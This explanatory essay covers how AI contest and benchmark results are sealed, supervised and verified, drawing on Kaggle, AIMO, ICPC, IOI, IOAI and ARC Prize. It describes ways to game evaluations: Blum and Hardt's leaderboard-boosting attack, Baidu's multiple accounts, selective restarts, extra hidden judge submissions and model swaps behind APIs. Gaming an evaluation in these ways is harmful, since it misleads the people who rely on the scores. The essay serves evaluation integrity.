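In the simplest kind of contest, entrants download the test cases without the answers and upload a file of predictions. Kaggle secretly divides the test cases into a public part and a private part. As Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Kaggle's server scores every upload on both parts but shows only the score on the public part, which sets the live public ranking. When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which decide the winners, so tuning a program to the quirks of the public part doesn't help in the end.

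Kaggle contests also limit how often teams can submit. The Pokémon Company's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?*, a 2026 contest for programs that play a card game, allows each team five submissions a day. Teams must usually choose one or two submissions for the final ranking before the deadline. Otherwise, a team with 200 submissions could be ranked by whichever one happened to do best on the private part of the test.

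In a contest that collects predictions, entrants have the test questions and could answer some by hand. In a code competition, they upload a program instead. ARC Prize, which runs contests on puzzles and games, gives typical instructions, asking entrants to write a notebook (a document containing runnable code), choose a processor and submit. Kaggle then runs the program on hidden questions, without internet access and within a time limit.

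The program can read the questions, but it can send information back to its maker mainly through the score. A score out of 50 has 51 possible values, so one run reveals fewer than six bits. Running the program 42 times would reveal at most about 240 bits, or some thirty characters of plain text. A program could signal a little more by crashing or finishing early, but not enough to leak the exam.

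### Agents as entrants

The organisations that host Kaggle contests set many of the rules, including those on AI agents. ML Marathon is a university event whose contests run on Kaggle. Its *Code of Conduct & Rules* describes coding agents as "allowed and expected", though individual contests may restrict entrants to open models or particular hardware. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Andrey Lukyanenko describes a three-month contest in which agents wrote essentially all of his code while he chose what to try. His team came 93rd out of more than 6,000.

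In other contests, including the AI olympiad's model track, the AI system itself is the entry. The Pokémon contest runs continuous matches between the submitted agents.

Lukyanenko's medal shows what a skilled person can do with agents, much like the result of a regular group at CASP. A company that wants to say its agent won a Kaggle medal should enter the agent without a person choosing the direction, and announce that beforehand.

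### How scores leak the answers

Each score reveals a little information about the answers in a held-out set. Suppose a test has 90 yes-or-no questions. An entrant can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rises. After doing this for all 90 questions, the entrant knows the whole answer key.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack:

1. Submit many files of random yes-or-no answers. Each will be about half right.
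2. Discard the files that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining files gave.

Each remaining file scored slightly above chance on the public questions by luck, and the vote combines these small gains. With 4,000 public questions, 200 random files are enough to score about 55%, and 800 are enough to score about 60%. The same entry still scores 50% on the private questions because its answers are guesses. Few entrants do this on purpose, but anyone who repeatedly tries variants and keeps whatever raises the public score is doing a slower version of it.

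Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and the entrant's displayed score is 70. If the next submission scores 70.6, the display stays at 70. A later score of 71.3 changes it to 71, because the algorithm also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. The entrant can't tell whether a failed attempt was slightly better or much worse, and so can't identify small lucky gains and combine them.

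The Ladder makes the number of submissions matter far less. Under ordinary scoring, the error an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 10,000 submissions can create ten times as much error as 100. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so it rises by only about a quarter over the same range. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new entry is really better.

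They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did no harm, but there had also been little overfitting to prevent. Its drawback is that it doesn't reward entrants for real but small improvements.

The guarantee also weakens if one entrant has many accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed to keep the error low grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

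### Baidu's thirty accounts

That weakness became a practical concern the same year. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, let each team submit to its test server twice a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48 submissions. Over five days in March, the team submitted more than 40 times.

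The organisers said the team could have gained in two ways. It could pick the luckiest of many nearly identical systems, which might give a small but significant advantage, and it could use the test data to decide what to develop next. The organisers worried that the second advantage would carry over to Baidu's future entries, so they asked the company to stay out for 12 months. Baidu first called the episode an honest mistake. The South China Morning Post reported that, after an inquiry, Baidu dismissed a member of the team and said a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

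A limit on submissions works only as well as the organiser can tell who is submitting. A limit on API calls would have the same weakness if a company could spread its calls over several customers' accounts.

### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

Entrants who mostly follow the rules overfit surprisingly little, according to Roelofs and colleagues, who compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The most popular of the contests they examined closely had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched well. In another, public scores for the top tenth of entries were too high by only about one percentage point.

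The few exceptions mostly had small or unusual test sets. One had only 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

Their data can't settle that question, because Kaggle already limited submissions and entrants knew that a private score would decide the prizes. That gave them good reason not to overfit to the public score. A developer who plans to announce the public score has the opposite incentive. Today's hard tests for AI are also much smaller, so their scores are less precise. For a system that gets 80% right, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 independent questions and 5.7 points on 50.

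### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, is among the strictest sealed tests of AI, but it has this problem of size. It has held three main contests on Kaggle since 2024. The terms of the first contest, set out in AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, required winning teams to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters. The largest prize was for scoring at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and the private problems.

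The third contest attracted more than 4,000 teams, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes the conditions from an entrant's perspective. Each program had five hours to solve 50 problems on one H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and could not call any outside service. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so a computer could mark it and a random guess would almost never be right. Programs had to answer the problems one at a time, in random order, without knowing what would come next.

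| Contest | Top score out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| AIMO 1 (2024) | 29 |
| AIMO 2 (2025) | 34 |
| AIMO 3 (2026) | 46 (highest leaderboard score Nitarach reports) |

The table understates the progress because the problems got harder. Those in the first contest were easier than International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the hardest in the third reached that level. Nobody won the $1.5 million prize for scoring 47, as Nakago (2026), another entrant, said in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*.

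Even with everything sealed, the scores were noisy. Nitarach submitted the same system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3. A new prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 and looked like an improvement, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Nitarach estimated that each run of the original system had a 5.6% chance of reaching 42. At that rate, a system submitted all 42 times the contest allowed would have about a 91% chance of getting a score of 42 at least once.

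Nakago thinks this noise decided the prizes. Much of it came from the rule about answering in order, because a program had to guess how long to spend on each problem. In Nakago's simulation, if 200 teams enter an erratic system, about four will reach 45 by luck, and a steadier system with a higher average has almost no chance of beating them all. Nakago suggests showing every problem at the start. An organiser could also run each finalist several times and rank the averages, which would cost more but remove much of the luck.

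A shared test also lets readers compare claims that companies announced separately. NVIDIA claimed gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad for Nemotron-Cascade-2, one of its small open models. On the AIMO 3 problems, the model did worse than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether the organisers allowed one attempt or a hundred. The gold claim may still be true, since writing proofs is a different task and gpt-oss-120b is about four times larger. But a reader who took the medal as a general ranking would have chosen the weaker model for this contest.

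In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced another contest, in which experts will mark proofs for six olympiad-style problems. It admits only models from three "fully open" families, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, whose makers also publish the training data. Anyone can search that data for the test problems, which is a far better check on contamination than a company's assurance.

Open models have also entered the official olympiad, and at least one entrant in 2026 published a score well short of perfect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a Nemotron system scored 30 out of 42, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

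But a contest for open models can't show what the strongest systems can do. When First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten research problems in October, the best solved nine and the one built on an open model solved none.

### When the developer keeps the model

In March 2025 the AIMO Prize and OpenAI tested closed models on the AIMO 2 problems. According to Nitarach's summary, commercial models solved all 50 when given enough computing power, while the best open entry on Kaggle solved 34. The gap is partly because Kaggle entrants had fixed limits on computing power.

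To run its models in a Kaggle notebook, OpenAI would have had to hand over their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so the problems had to go to OpenAI instead. The AIMO Prize then had to trust OpenAI to run the models it named, count the attempts honestly, keep people from intervening and not reuse the problems. The prize had not needed to trust Kaggle's entrants in these ways, though nothing suggests that OpenAI broke that trust.

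In any test of a closed model, the developer won't hand over the weights, because someone who copied them could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. The examiner also won't share the questions, since anyone with a copy could train a model on them. There are four main ways to bring the model and the questions together.

| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the examiner must trust |
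| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer uploads the model | The examiner will not copy or lose the weights | The uploaded model is the one in the announcement |
| The examiner uses an API with logging switched off | The examiner will report the result fairly | The developer keeps no questions, runs the named model and gives it no human help |
| The examiner visits the developer | The visitor will not take away trade secrets | The machine has no hidden connection or copy of the questions |
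| Both sides use secure hardware | The chip and the approved program will protect the weights | The chip and the approved program will protect the questions |

Uploading the model gives the examiner the most control. This suits open models, whose weights are already public, but the developer of a closed model bears nearly all the risk. The examiner also needs enough hardware to run the model. The weights of gpt-oss-120b alone took up about 75 of the 80 gigabytes on AIMO's processor, and larger models need many processors.

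With an API, the examiner sends questions over the internet to the developer's computers, which send back answers. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the examiner can't check whether it has kept that promise. If a later model recites the questions, the examiner will know that they leaked, but it would be much harder to catch a developer who read them and wrote similar ones for training.

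The examiner can't control the hardware behind an API, but can limit an entry's cost and running time. For a 2025 contest, ARC Prize required that entries using public APIs cost less than $1,000 and finish within eight hours. Entries that needed their own computing got eight hours on one specified processor.

An API also makes it hard to know which model gave the answers. A company could send the examiner's questions to a stronger model, or later release a different model from the one tested. The Decoder reported that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse in ARC Prize's tests than the preview had. Companies often change models before release, so this doesn't imply deceit.

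If the examiner visits, staff can load the model onto a machine that is disconnected from the internet. The examiner brings the questions on a drive, watches the run, takes the answers away and wipes the machine. This rules out most human help and makes it harder for staff to keep a copy of the questions. But it is slow, and a model spread over hundreds of processors in a working data centre is hard to isolate.

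Secure hardware reduces how much the developer and the examiner have to trust each other. The developer encrypts the weights and the examiner encrypts the questions. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and each side checks that this is the program they both approved before releasing its decryption key. The chip then runs the test in protected memory and releases only the score. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and their own review of the program. Researchers have broken such protections by physically tampering with machines, so it would be better to keep the test machine in a third party's building than in the developer's.

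The best choice depends largely on whether the examiner wants to reuse the questions. First Proof ran its test from October 2 to 5 and published the problems and all the answers on October 14, so it needed secrecy for only a short time. An API is probably good enough for a test like that, although doubts about the model's identity remain. An examiner who wants to use the same questions for years should insist on a visit or secure hardware. The developer must also not have seen the questions beforehand. OpenAI had seen much of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for.

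Examiners can make a small bank of questions last longer by changing the details. Štefánik and colleagues turn olympiad problems into templates, each with a short program that computes the answer. In one, the lengths of a triangle's sides can vary within limits, so every model can get a different triangle. A model that has memorised the answer will fail, but one that has memorised the method may still pass. For their own contest, they also keep 30 problems permanently private and run entrants' programs offline on their own servers.

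### Sealing a file with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. For "abc", the string begins ba7816bf, and changing a single letter produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

A developer can use this to commit to a system and a claim without revealing either:

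1. Put the claim, the harness, the settings and the hash of the model's weights into one file.
2. Add a long random number to the file.
3. Compute the file's hash and publish it, or lodge it with a third party that records the date.
4. Take the test.
5. Publish the file. Anyone can now compute its hash and check that it matches.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a predicted olympiad score, a rival could hash every whole number from 0 to 42 and see which one matched.

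The examiner can seal the questions and the marking scheme in the same way.

A hash would have cleared up some of the confusion after the Shanghai olympiad, when some coverage credited RedNote's public model with a score that an internal system had earned. If RedNote had published the hash of its competition weights before the exam, anyone who downloaded the public model in August could have checked within minutes whether the files were the same. The public can't make this check on a model that stays closed. A visiting examiner can hash the weights on the machine, but outsiders using an API can't tell whether the committed file is producing the answers.

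A matching hash proves that one file is unchanged, but not that the developer sealed no others. A developer could seal 43 predictions, one for each possible olympiad score, and later reveal only the correct one, which would still be genuine and correctly dated.

A register could limit each company to one sealed file per test, counting files from its subsidiaries and contractors as its own, so that nobody can again use thirty accounts to get around a limit. If the register allows more than one, it should publish how many each company submits and require the company to open them all by a fixed date. Any file still sealed after that date would count as a failed prediction.

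## Supervising the run

A hash can show that nobody changed a model before a test, but not that the model worked alone. When a company runs its own system, the contest's computers record when the questions went out, when each answer came back and whether it was right. In between, an engineer could reword a prompt, choose the better of two programs or restart a run that was going badly, and those records would look the same.

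Organisers can watch the run, ask for logs afterwards or take the company's word. Programming and AI contests have tried or planned all three since 2025.

### Two companies at the ICPC finals

The ICPC watches its human teams closely. For the 50th World Finals, ICPC's *Programming Environment* describes workstations with no internet connection and with the programming tools' AI features turned off. A webcam records video and sound throughout the contest, and nobody may block it.

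Most published accounts of the AI entries at the 2025 finals come from the companies. At the finals, held in Baku on 4 September, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google DeepMind's solved 10. The best human team solved 11.

DeepMind took part remotely. Lin and Cheng (2025) wrote in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini competed live under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours.

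OpenAI received the problems in the same PDF as the students and had the same five hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI sent its programs directly to an official ICPC judge, who evaluated them in parallel with the students' entries. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest one on the ninth submission.

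A person could easily help by choosing what to submit, so it matters that OpenAI gave this job to a model. The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time, but they would not have affected first place, because the ICPC uses time only to break ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, and no human team solved all 12.

The choice of start time matters more for DeepMind's claim that Gemini would have come second. Lin and Cheng give Gemini's total time as 677 minutes, but do not specify whether they counted from the students' start or from Gemini's own, ten minutes later. The ICPC adds up the time from the start to each solution, so for ten solved problems the two methods differ by 100 minutes. An organiser who lets entrants start late should decide before the contest which start time counts.

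The ICPC confirmed that DeepMind's solutions were complete and accepted but, like the IMO two months earlier, did not review how the company's system had produced them.

The results make extensive human help unlikely. Gemini solved one problem, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, within the first half hour. No university team solved it in five hours. A hidden helper would have needed to be much faster than 139 of the best student teams in the world. This is not proof, because DeepMind has access to exceptional programmers, and Lin and Cheng thank several for their insights. The results also do little to rule out small interventions, such as stopping a program that was heading in the wrong direction.

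The plans ICPC posted in July 2026 for its next finals describe equipment only for human teams. They don't specify whether AI systems would take part or who would supervise them.

### One company in the hall, others on their honour

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in Sucre, Bolivia, the organisers could supervise some AI entrants better than others. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* record that the president told the general assembly of national delegations that one company was competing on site, under supervision and at the same time as the students. The president said four others were competing remotely and that the organisers could not guarantee how much people would intervene. The minutes of the IOI's smaller international committee mention only two remote companies, which were to start an hour after the students.

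The committee drafted different wording for the two groups. The on-site company could say that IOI staff had verified there was "no meaningful human interaction". Remote companies had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this, because their category relied on the honour system. Both groups could say that they had followed the students' time and submission limits. The organisers could enforce those limits remotely because the technical committee had added an interface for AI contestants to the olympiad's grading software.

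This is a sensible way to label results because readers can see which conditions the organisers checked and which depend on the company's honesty. Its weakness is that the draft did not define "meaningful" interaction. Restarting a crashed machine probably would not count, but restarting one that has just produced a poor answer would.

Companies could publish results only with the IOI's approval, and no sooner than a week after the start of the closing ceremony. The IOI also asked every company for a detailed list of all human interaction, to help it write better rules later.

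The arrangements were late and informal. The invitations came out of sponsorship talks, without the committee's involvement. The president said that no company had signed an agreement and that a protocol existed only for the one company on site. On 28 July, after delegations had arrived, the committee considered the wording for announcements.

Many delegates were angry that they had not heard about the contest earlier. Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying and were not given a figure. The president apologised for the poor communication. In a straw poll, a solid majority said they were "mostly okay" with the AI contest planned for the next day, on the understanding that this did not commit them to another. New Zealand later moved to remove the president, citing the lack of transparency along with several more serious complaints unrelated to AI. The motion failed because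 it needed a two-thirds majority and the vote was 39 to 34 in favour, with three abstentions.

Delegates objected much less to the idea of an AI contest than to how this one had come about. After a long discussion later in the week, they supported future AI contests by 32 to 1 in another straw poll, with a strong push to hold them only on site. The scientific committee agreed. It wanted companies to bring their hardware and the IOI to monitor it, and recommended that the IOI accept only on-site results as official. It aimed to leave the students' contest undisturbed and to prevent uncontrolled human help or leaks of the tasks.

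The best-known result came from the unsupervised group. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Enters 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics* reports that OpenAI entered the online track, and calls the entry "a significant validation" of AI's ability to solve such problems under competitive conditions. Only five of the 330 students finished ahead of OpenAI's system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. A year earlier, the company's system had narrowly missed a bronze medal.

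Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world's top programming competitions* (2025) adds that OpenAI came first among the AI systems. That ranking is hard to interpret because the IOI's draft rules barred companies from mentioning one another in their results, and its minutes are inconsistent about how many took part. The minutes also give no scores for any AI entrant and do not name the on-site company, so they provide no supervised result to compare with OpenAI's.

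### An unsupervised run that beat every student

Delegates' support did not quickly lead to a formal AI contest. In February 2026, the president said he intended to hold one at that summer's olympiad in Tashkent, but the secretary pointed out that the committee had not agreed to it. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* record that the committee set up a working group and that one member wanted a clear plan by June. The IOI's published 2026 contest rules cover only students. It is unclear whether an official AI contest took place.

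NVIDIA ran a system on the 2026 problems during the olympiad, before the problems became public. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best student scored 498.27, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 361.12. The researchers say they used the olympiad's submission platform and followed the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access. They also state in a footnote that their system was not an official contestant and that the IOI did not supervise the run.

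The system depended heavily on the judge's feedback. IOI problems have several parts, called subtasks, and a contestant learns the score on each after every submission. NVIDIA's method used this feedback in five rounds:

1. The model wrote 200 candidate programs for a problem.
2. Software grouped similar programs and picked ten that differed from one another.
3. The judge scored the ten on each subtask.
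4. The model saw those scores and three of the earlier programs, then wrote a new batch.

In the last round of the live run, the model wrote 1,000 programs. It also created test inputs and a scoring script to help choose the final ten submissions.

An earlier experiment shows how much feedback raised the score. On the 2025 problems, a general version of the model averaged 343.9 points after its first ten submissions per problem, below the gold cutoff of 438.3, and 502.0 after all fifty. A company that secretly made extra submissions to a copy of the judge could therefore raise its score without anyone changing the answers. To prevent this, the supervisor has to control who can use the judge, as well as who can talk to the model.

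The IOI also prohibits using feedback to work out the hidden test cases and then writing a program that fits only those cases. The rule counts this as cheating if the program would do significantly worse on an equivalent set of tests, such as one generated from a different random seed. Organisers could apply the same check to AI entries without knowing how a company ran its system.

After the olympiad, NVIDIA ran the standard version of its method five more times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The reruns offer some reassurance about the live score, because a result that depended on secret human help would be hard to repeat without it. They also make the comparison with students more precise. The system typically beat the best student, but its lowest rerun score would have fallen about three points short.

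NVIDIA carried out the reruns itself, so they do not settle the matter. The company plans to release the competition model and the software needed to run it, which would let outsiders repeat the test. But the problems are now public, so outsiders would need a hash of the model from before the contest to rule out that it was later trained on them.

### Written rules for machines

The AI olympiad's model track in August 2026 had the most detailed rules of the three contests. Entrants had to build machine-learning solutions, so an AI agent had to write code that trained another model. The track ran in two six-hour sessions, on 4 and 6 August, with three problems in each and up to 50 submissions per problem.

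Operators could do very little beyond starting the run. IOAI's *AI Model Track* says that they had to use a short starting prompt and, if the system stopped, could enter only a "continuation" prompt. The organisers supplied both prompts. The agent had to submit its own work with credentials from IOAI. Operators could watch its output and restart supporting services if an outside service failed.

Fixed prompts allow some human involvement while limiting how much people can help. An operator who can send only one prewritten sentence can choose when to send it, but cannot suggest how to solve the problem by writing, for example, "try sorting the data first".

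IOAI let systems use different tools, but entrants had to declare whether they had used internet access, search, code execution, private tools, several agents or prompts written by people. The contest therefore tests whole systems as developers would use them. This also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because a system that searched the web may finish above a better one that did not.

Registration opened on 1 June, and IOAI later extended the deadline from 15 to 27 July. Each organisation could enter three systems, and at most one of them could use a model closed to the public. IOAI weakened this limit on private testing by counting each business unit of a large company as a separate organisation if it had its own vice-president or equivalent. A company with ten such units could have entered thirty systems, ten of them using internal models.

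No entrant could withdraw after taking part, but after seeing its percentile scores, a company had 48 hours to decide whether to appear on the leaderboard under its own name or a pseudonym. These rules kept bad scores in the public record while letting companies avoid embarrassment. A company with several systems could enter the best under its own name and the others under pseudonyms, so readers still could not work out its success rate.

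Only named entries could win medals, and only after the company handed over a confidential record of both sessions. The record had to include the model's timestamped inputs and outputs, every tool call, the work of any subagents, and all prompts written by people. IOAI said that only jury members assigned to verification would see it. The jury could include a representative of each entrant, so IOAI would need to keep competitors from seeing one another's records.

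Only public models with reproducible results could win awards, though internal models could appear in the ranking. That rule is fair for a contest that gives out certificates, but it excludes the unreleased models behind many capability announcements. A public model could also be hard to check if its maker replaced it during the review. IOAI allowed six weeks from 10 August for further entries and reviews, which would put the awards around 21 September. The tested version would need to remain available until then.

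### Choices for the supervisor

Stricter supervision is not always better, because some precautions exclude the systems that people most want to test.

| Choice | Strict option and its advantage | Looser option and its advantage | How a breach might show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | On site, where staff can see the people and machines | In the developer's data centre, so that the largest systems can enter | Staff notice it, or independent reruns score much lower |
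| Clock | Everyone starts together, so nobody has extra time to obtain the questions | AI starts later, so that it cannot pass answers to students | A correct answer arrives implausibly soon after the questions |
| Network | No connection except to the judge, which shuts out helpers and search engines | Open access, which shows what the system can do in normal use | Network records show other traffic, or an answer copies a web page |
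| Tools | The same list for everyone, which makes scores comparable | Any declared tool, which tests the system people would actually use | Logs contain a tool missing from the declaration |
| Restarts | None, so nobody can discard a bad run | Allowed after technical faults, so that a crash does not waste the test | Restarts mostly follow poor scores |
| Logs | The organiser records the run as it happens | The company supplies logs later, so that it can protect its secrets | Times or programs do not match the judge's records |

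Where the run takes place largely determines which systems can take part. NVIDIA used up to 760 processors during its live run, which no olympiad could reasonably install beside the contestants. In Sucre, a power cut on the first contest day left the hall on batteries for 20 minutes, and the diesel generator did not work. If a company brings a laptop connected to a distant data centre, staff in the hall can watch only the laptop. Sending the supervisor to the operators makes more sense for a system that large. The organisers could also film the operators, as the ICPC films its teams, although the camera might miss a helper in another room.

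A ban on internet access is similarly hard to check from a distance. A remote system has to communicate with the contest's judge, so its machines are not fully disconnected. In practice, the company promises that the model's tools cannot reach anything else. An on-site supervisor can inspect the cables and network settings. At the IOI, students may be disqualified for running a single "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable.

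The best starting time depends on who already knows the questions. At the IOI, delegation leaders see the tasks the evening before so that they can translate them, so the rules quarantine the students from the leaders. A remote company isn't quarantined unless the organiser arranges it. Having the company start an hour late protects the students, but somebody could send it the tasks during that hour, and a public scoreboard could show it which problems are easiest. The safest arrangement is probably to start everyone together and stop the company from sending messages into the hall.

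Restarts usually get too little attention because they can look like ordinary maintenance. Suppose a system solves a hard problem in 30% of its runs, and an operator can recognise a failing run early enough to start again. One restart raises the chance of success to 51%, and two raise it to 66%. IOAI's operators could see the model's output, so they had the information needed to restart failing runs.

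A supervisor can check whether restarts happen mostly in runs that were going badly. If half the runs were going badly, the probability that six restarts would all fall in those runs by chance is one in 64. That is a reason to ask questions but does not prove cheating, since a technical fault can itself make a run go badly. The supervisor should also check whether the outside service was failing for other users at the same time. A simpler rule would require the system to resume from its last saved state after a fault, rather than start the problem again.

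Logs are most useful when the supervisor can compare them with records the company does not control. If Kaggle received a program at 14:05, the log should show the agent writing that program before 14:05 and submitting it at that time. Recording a hash of the log with a third party every few minutes would make it much harder to falsify the log afterwards.

This would still not catch an engineer who typed a hint during the run and labelled it as the model's own output. If the model's weights are public, the jury can feed the logged text back into the model and calculate how likely it was to produce each word. A long passage that the model would almost never write suggests another source. For an internal model, the jury would need the company's help to do this.

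## Disclosing compute, attempts and software

A supervisor can confirm that an AI system worked alone and finished on time without learning how much work it did. A student at the mathematics olympiad works alone for four and a half hours a day. A system that makes a thousand attempts in parallel in that time does 4,500 hours of work, about six months without a break. OpenAI said its model sat the 2025 olympiad under the students' rules, and the time limit was the same. David Michael Roberts joked in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that nine hours of computing sounds less modest if the machines are using 1.21 gigawatts.

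### What repeated attempts can do

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts produce at least one success 99.4% of the time.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 | At least one success in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
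| 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

A system that makes many attempts still has to pick out a correct solution from the wrong ones. Choosing at random from the 100 attempts brings the success rate back to 5%. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. On average it accepts 4.5 of the five correct solutions and 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted solutions are correct. If it accepts just 1% of wrong solutions, that share rises to 83%. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so repeated attempts help most when software can check the answer. If the answer is a number, a system can also submit the one it reaches most often, which works well if it rarely repeats the same wrong answer.

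Sometimes a person chooses which of a model's attempts to report. OpenAI disclosed that some of its February 2026 answers to the First Proof research problems were the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", so those answers show what the model and a person with good judgement can do together.

The formula can mislead when problems differ in difficulty. A system that solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the others has an average success rate of 5%. With 100 attempts at each problem, it will solve about half of them, while the formula applied to the average predicts 99.4%. A developer should therefore publish the success rate on each problem as well as the average.

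### Eight things to disclose

The AI olympiad's 2026 rules cover much of what a reader needs, with some gaps.

| Item | What it reveals | IOAI rules for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | How much of the score comes from repetition | At most 50 submissions per problem; no count of drafts |
| Tokens | Roughly how much work the model did | Expected, input and output |
| Elapsed time | Whether the run fits the contest | Expected |
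| Dollar cost | Who could afford to repeat it | Expected |
| Hardware | The most computing the run could have used | Not listed |
| Harness | Whether customers can get the same system | Tools, agents, prompts and scaffolding declared |
| Selection method | Whether software, a model or a person chose the answer | The model must submit; how it chooses is not listed |
| Preparation | How much computing went into training for this test | Not listed |

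The last item is the easiest to forget. A company could spend millions of dollars training a model on olympiad problems and then solve the competition problems for a few dollars. That price would be accurate for the run, but readers could learn little from it about what the same model would cost on a different kind of problem.

IOAI wants the efficiency figures partly to rank systems that tie on quality, which gives companies a reason to understate those figures. It also publishes each system's percentile but not its score, so a reader might learn that a run cost $400 without knowing how many points the system earned.

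Time and token counts are more useful when reported together. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives both for the problems its system solved from an American university contest, and puts an asterisk on the four of twelve that it solved only after the contest had ended. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, or about 1,060 tokens a second. If the model generated most of those tokens itself, it was probably pursuing many approaches at once, because a large model usually generates a single stream of text much more slowly.

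### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize is a non-profit that makes the ARC-AGI tests. The first two versions are sets of visual puzzles, and the third is a set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize began certifying scores because developers used different data, prompts and methods to produce their own, which made the scores confusing to compare.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs the main tests itself. It sends hidden tasks to the developer's API after the developer has agreed not to keep them. It calls these tasks "semi-private" because some may leak anyway, and it compares scores on public and hidden tasks for signs of leaks. Web search and code execution are off unless the published settings include them. ARC Prize publishes the model's answers, running times and costs, and a replay of every move in the games. If a company manipulates its results, ARC Prize can remove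 them, announce the removal, and ban the company from future tests.

It calculates costs from the public price of tokens, not from what the developer pays to produce them. This is the right price for a customer, and outsiders can look it up. Each score comes from one run, though, so it partly reflects luck.

ARC Prize plots scores against costs. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that each line joins one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. The lines typically flatten as effort increases, so each extra point costs more than the last. Plotting cost also keeps readers from mistaking a cheap system for an expensive one that failed. ARC Prize (2025) reports that in late 2025 the winning Kaggle program scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Which is better depends on whether the extra 13.6 points are worth another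 $2 a task to the user.

The results OpenAI's o3 achieved in December 2024 show why such charts are useful. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview version scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI test at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The last 12 points multiplied the cost by about 100, though that ratio is uncertain. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* explains that the $200 was based on the price of a different OpenAI model, o1-pro, and that the expensive setting reportedly used about 172 times as many resources, which would put it at $34,400 a task. The 88% was a remarkable result, but few customers could have afforded it at either price.

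### The same model at 70% and 100%

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI had the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

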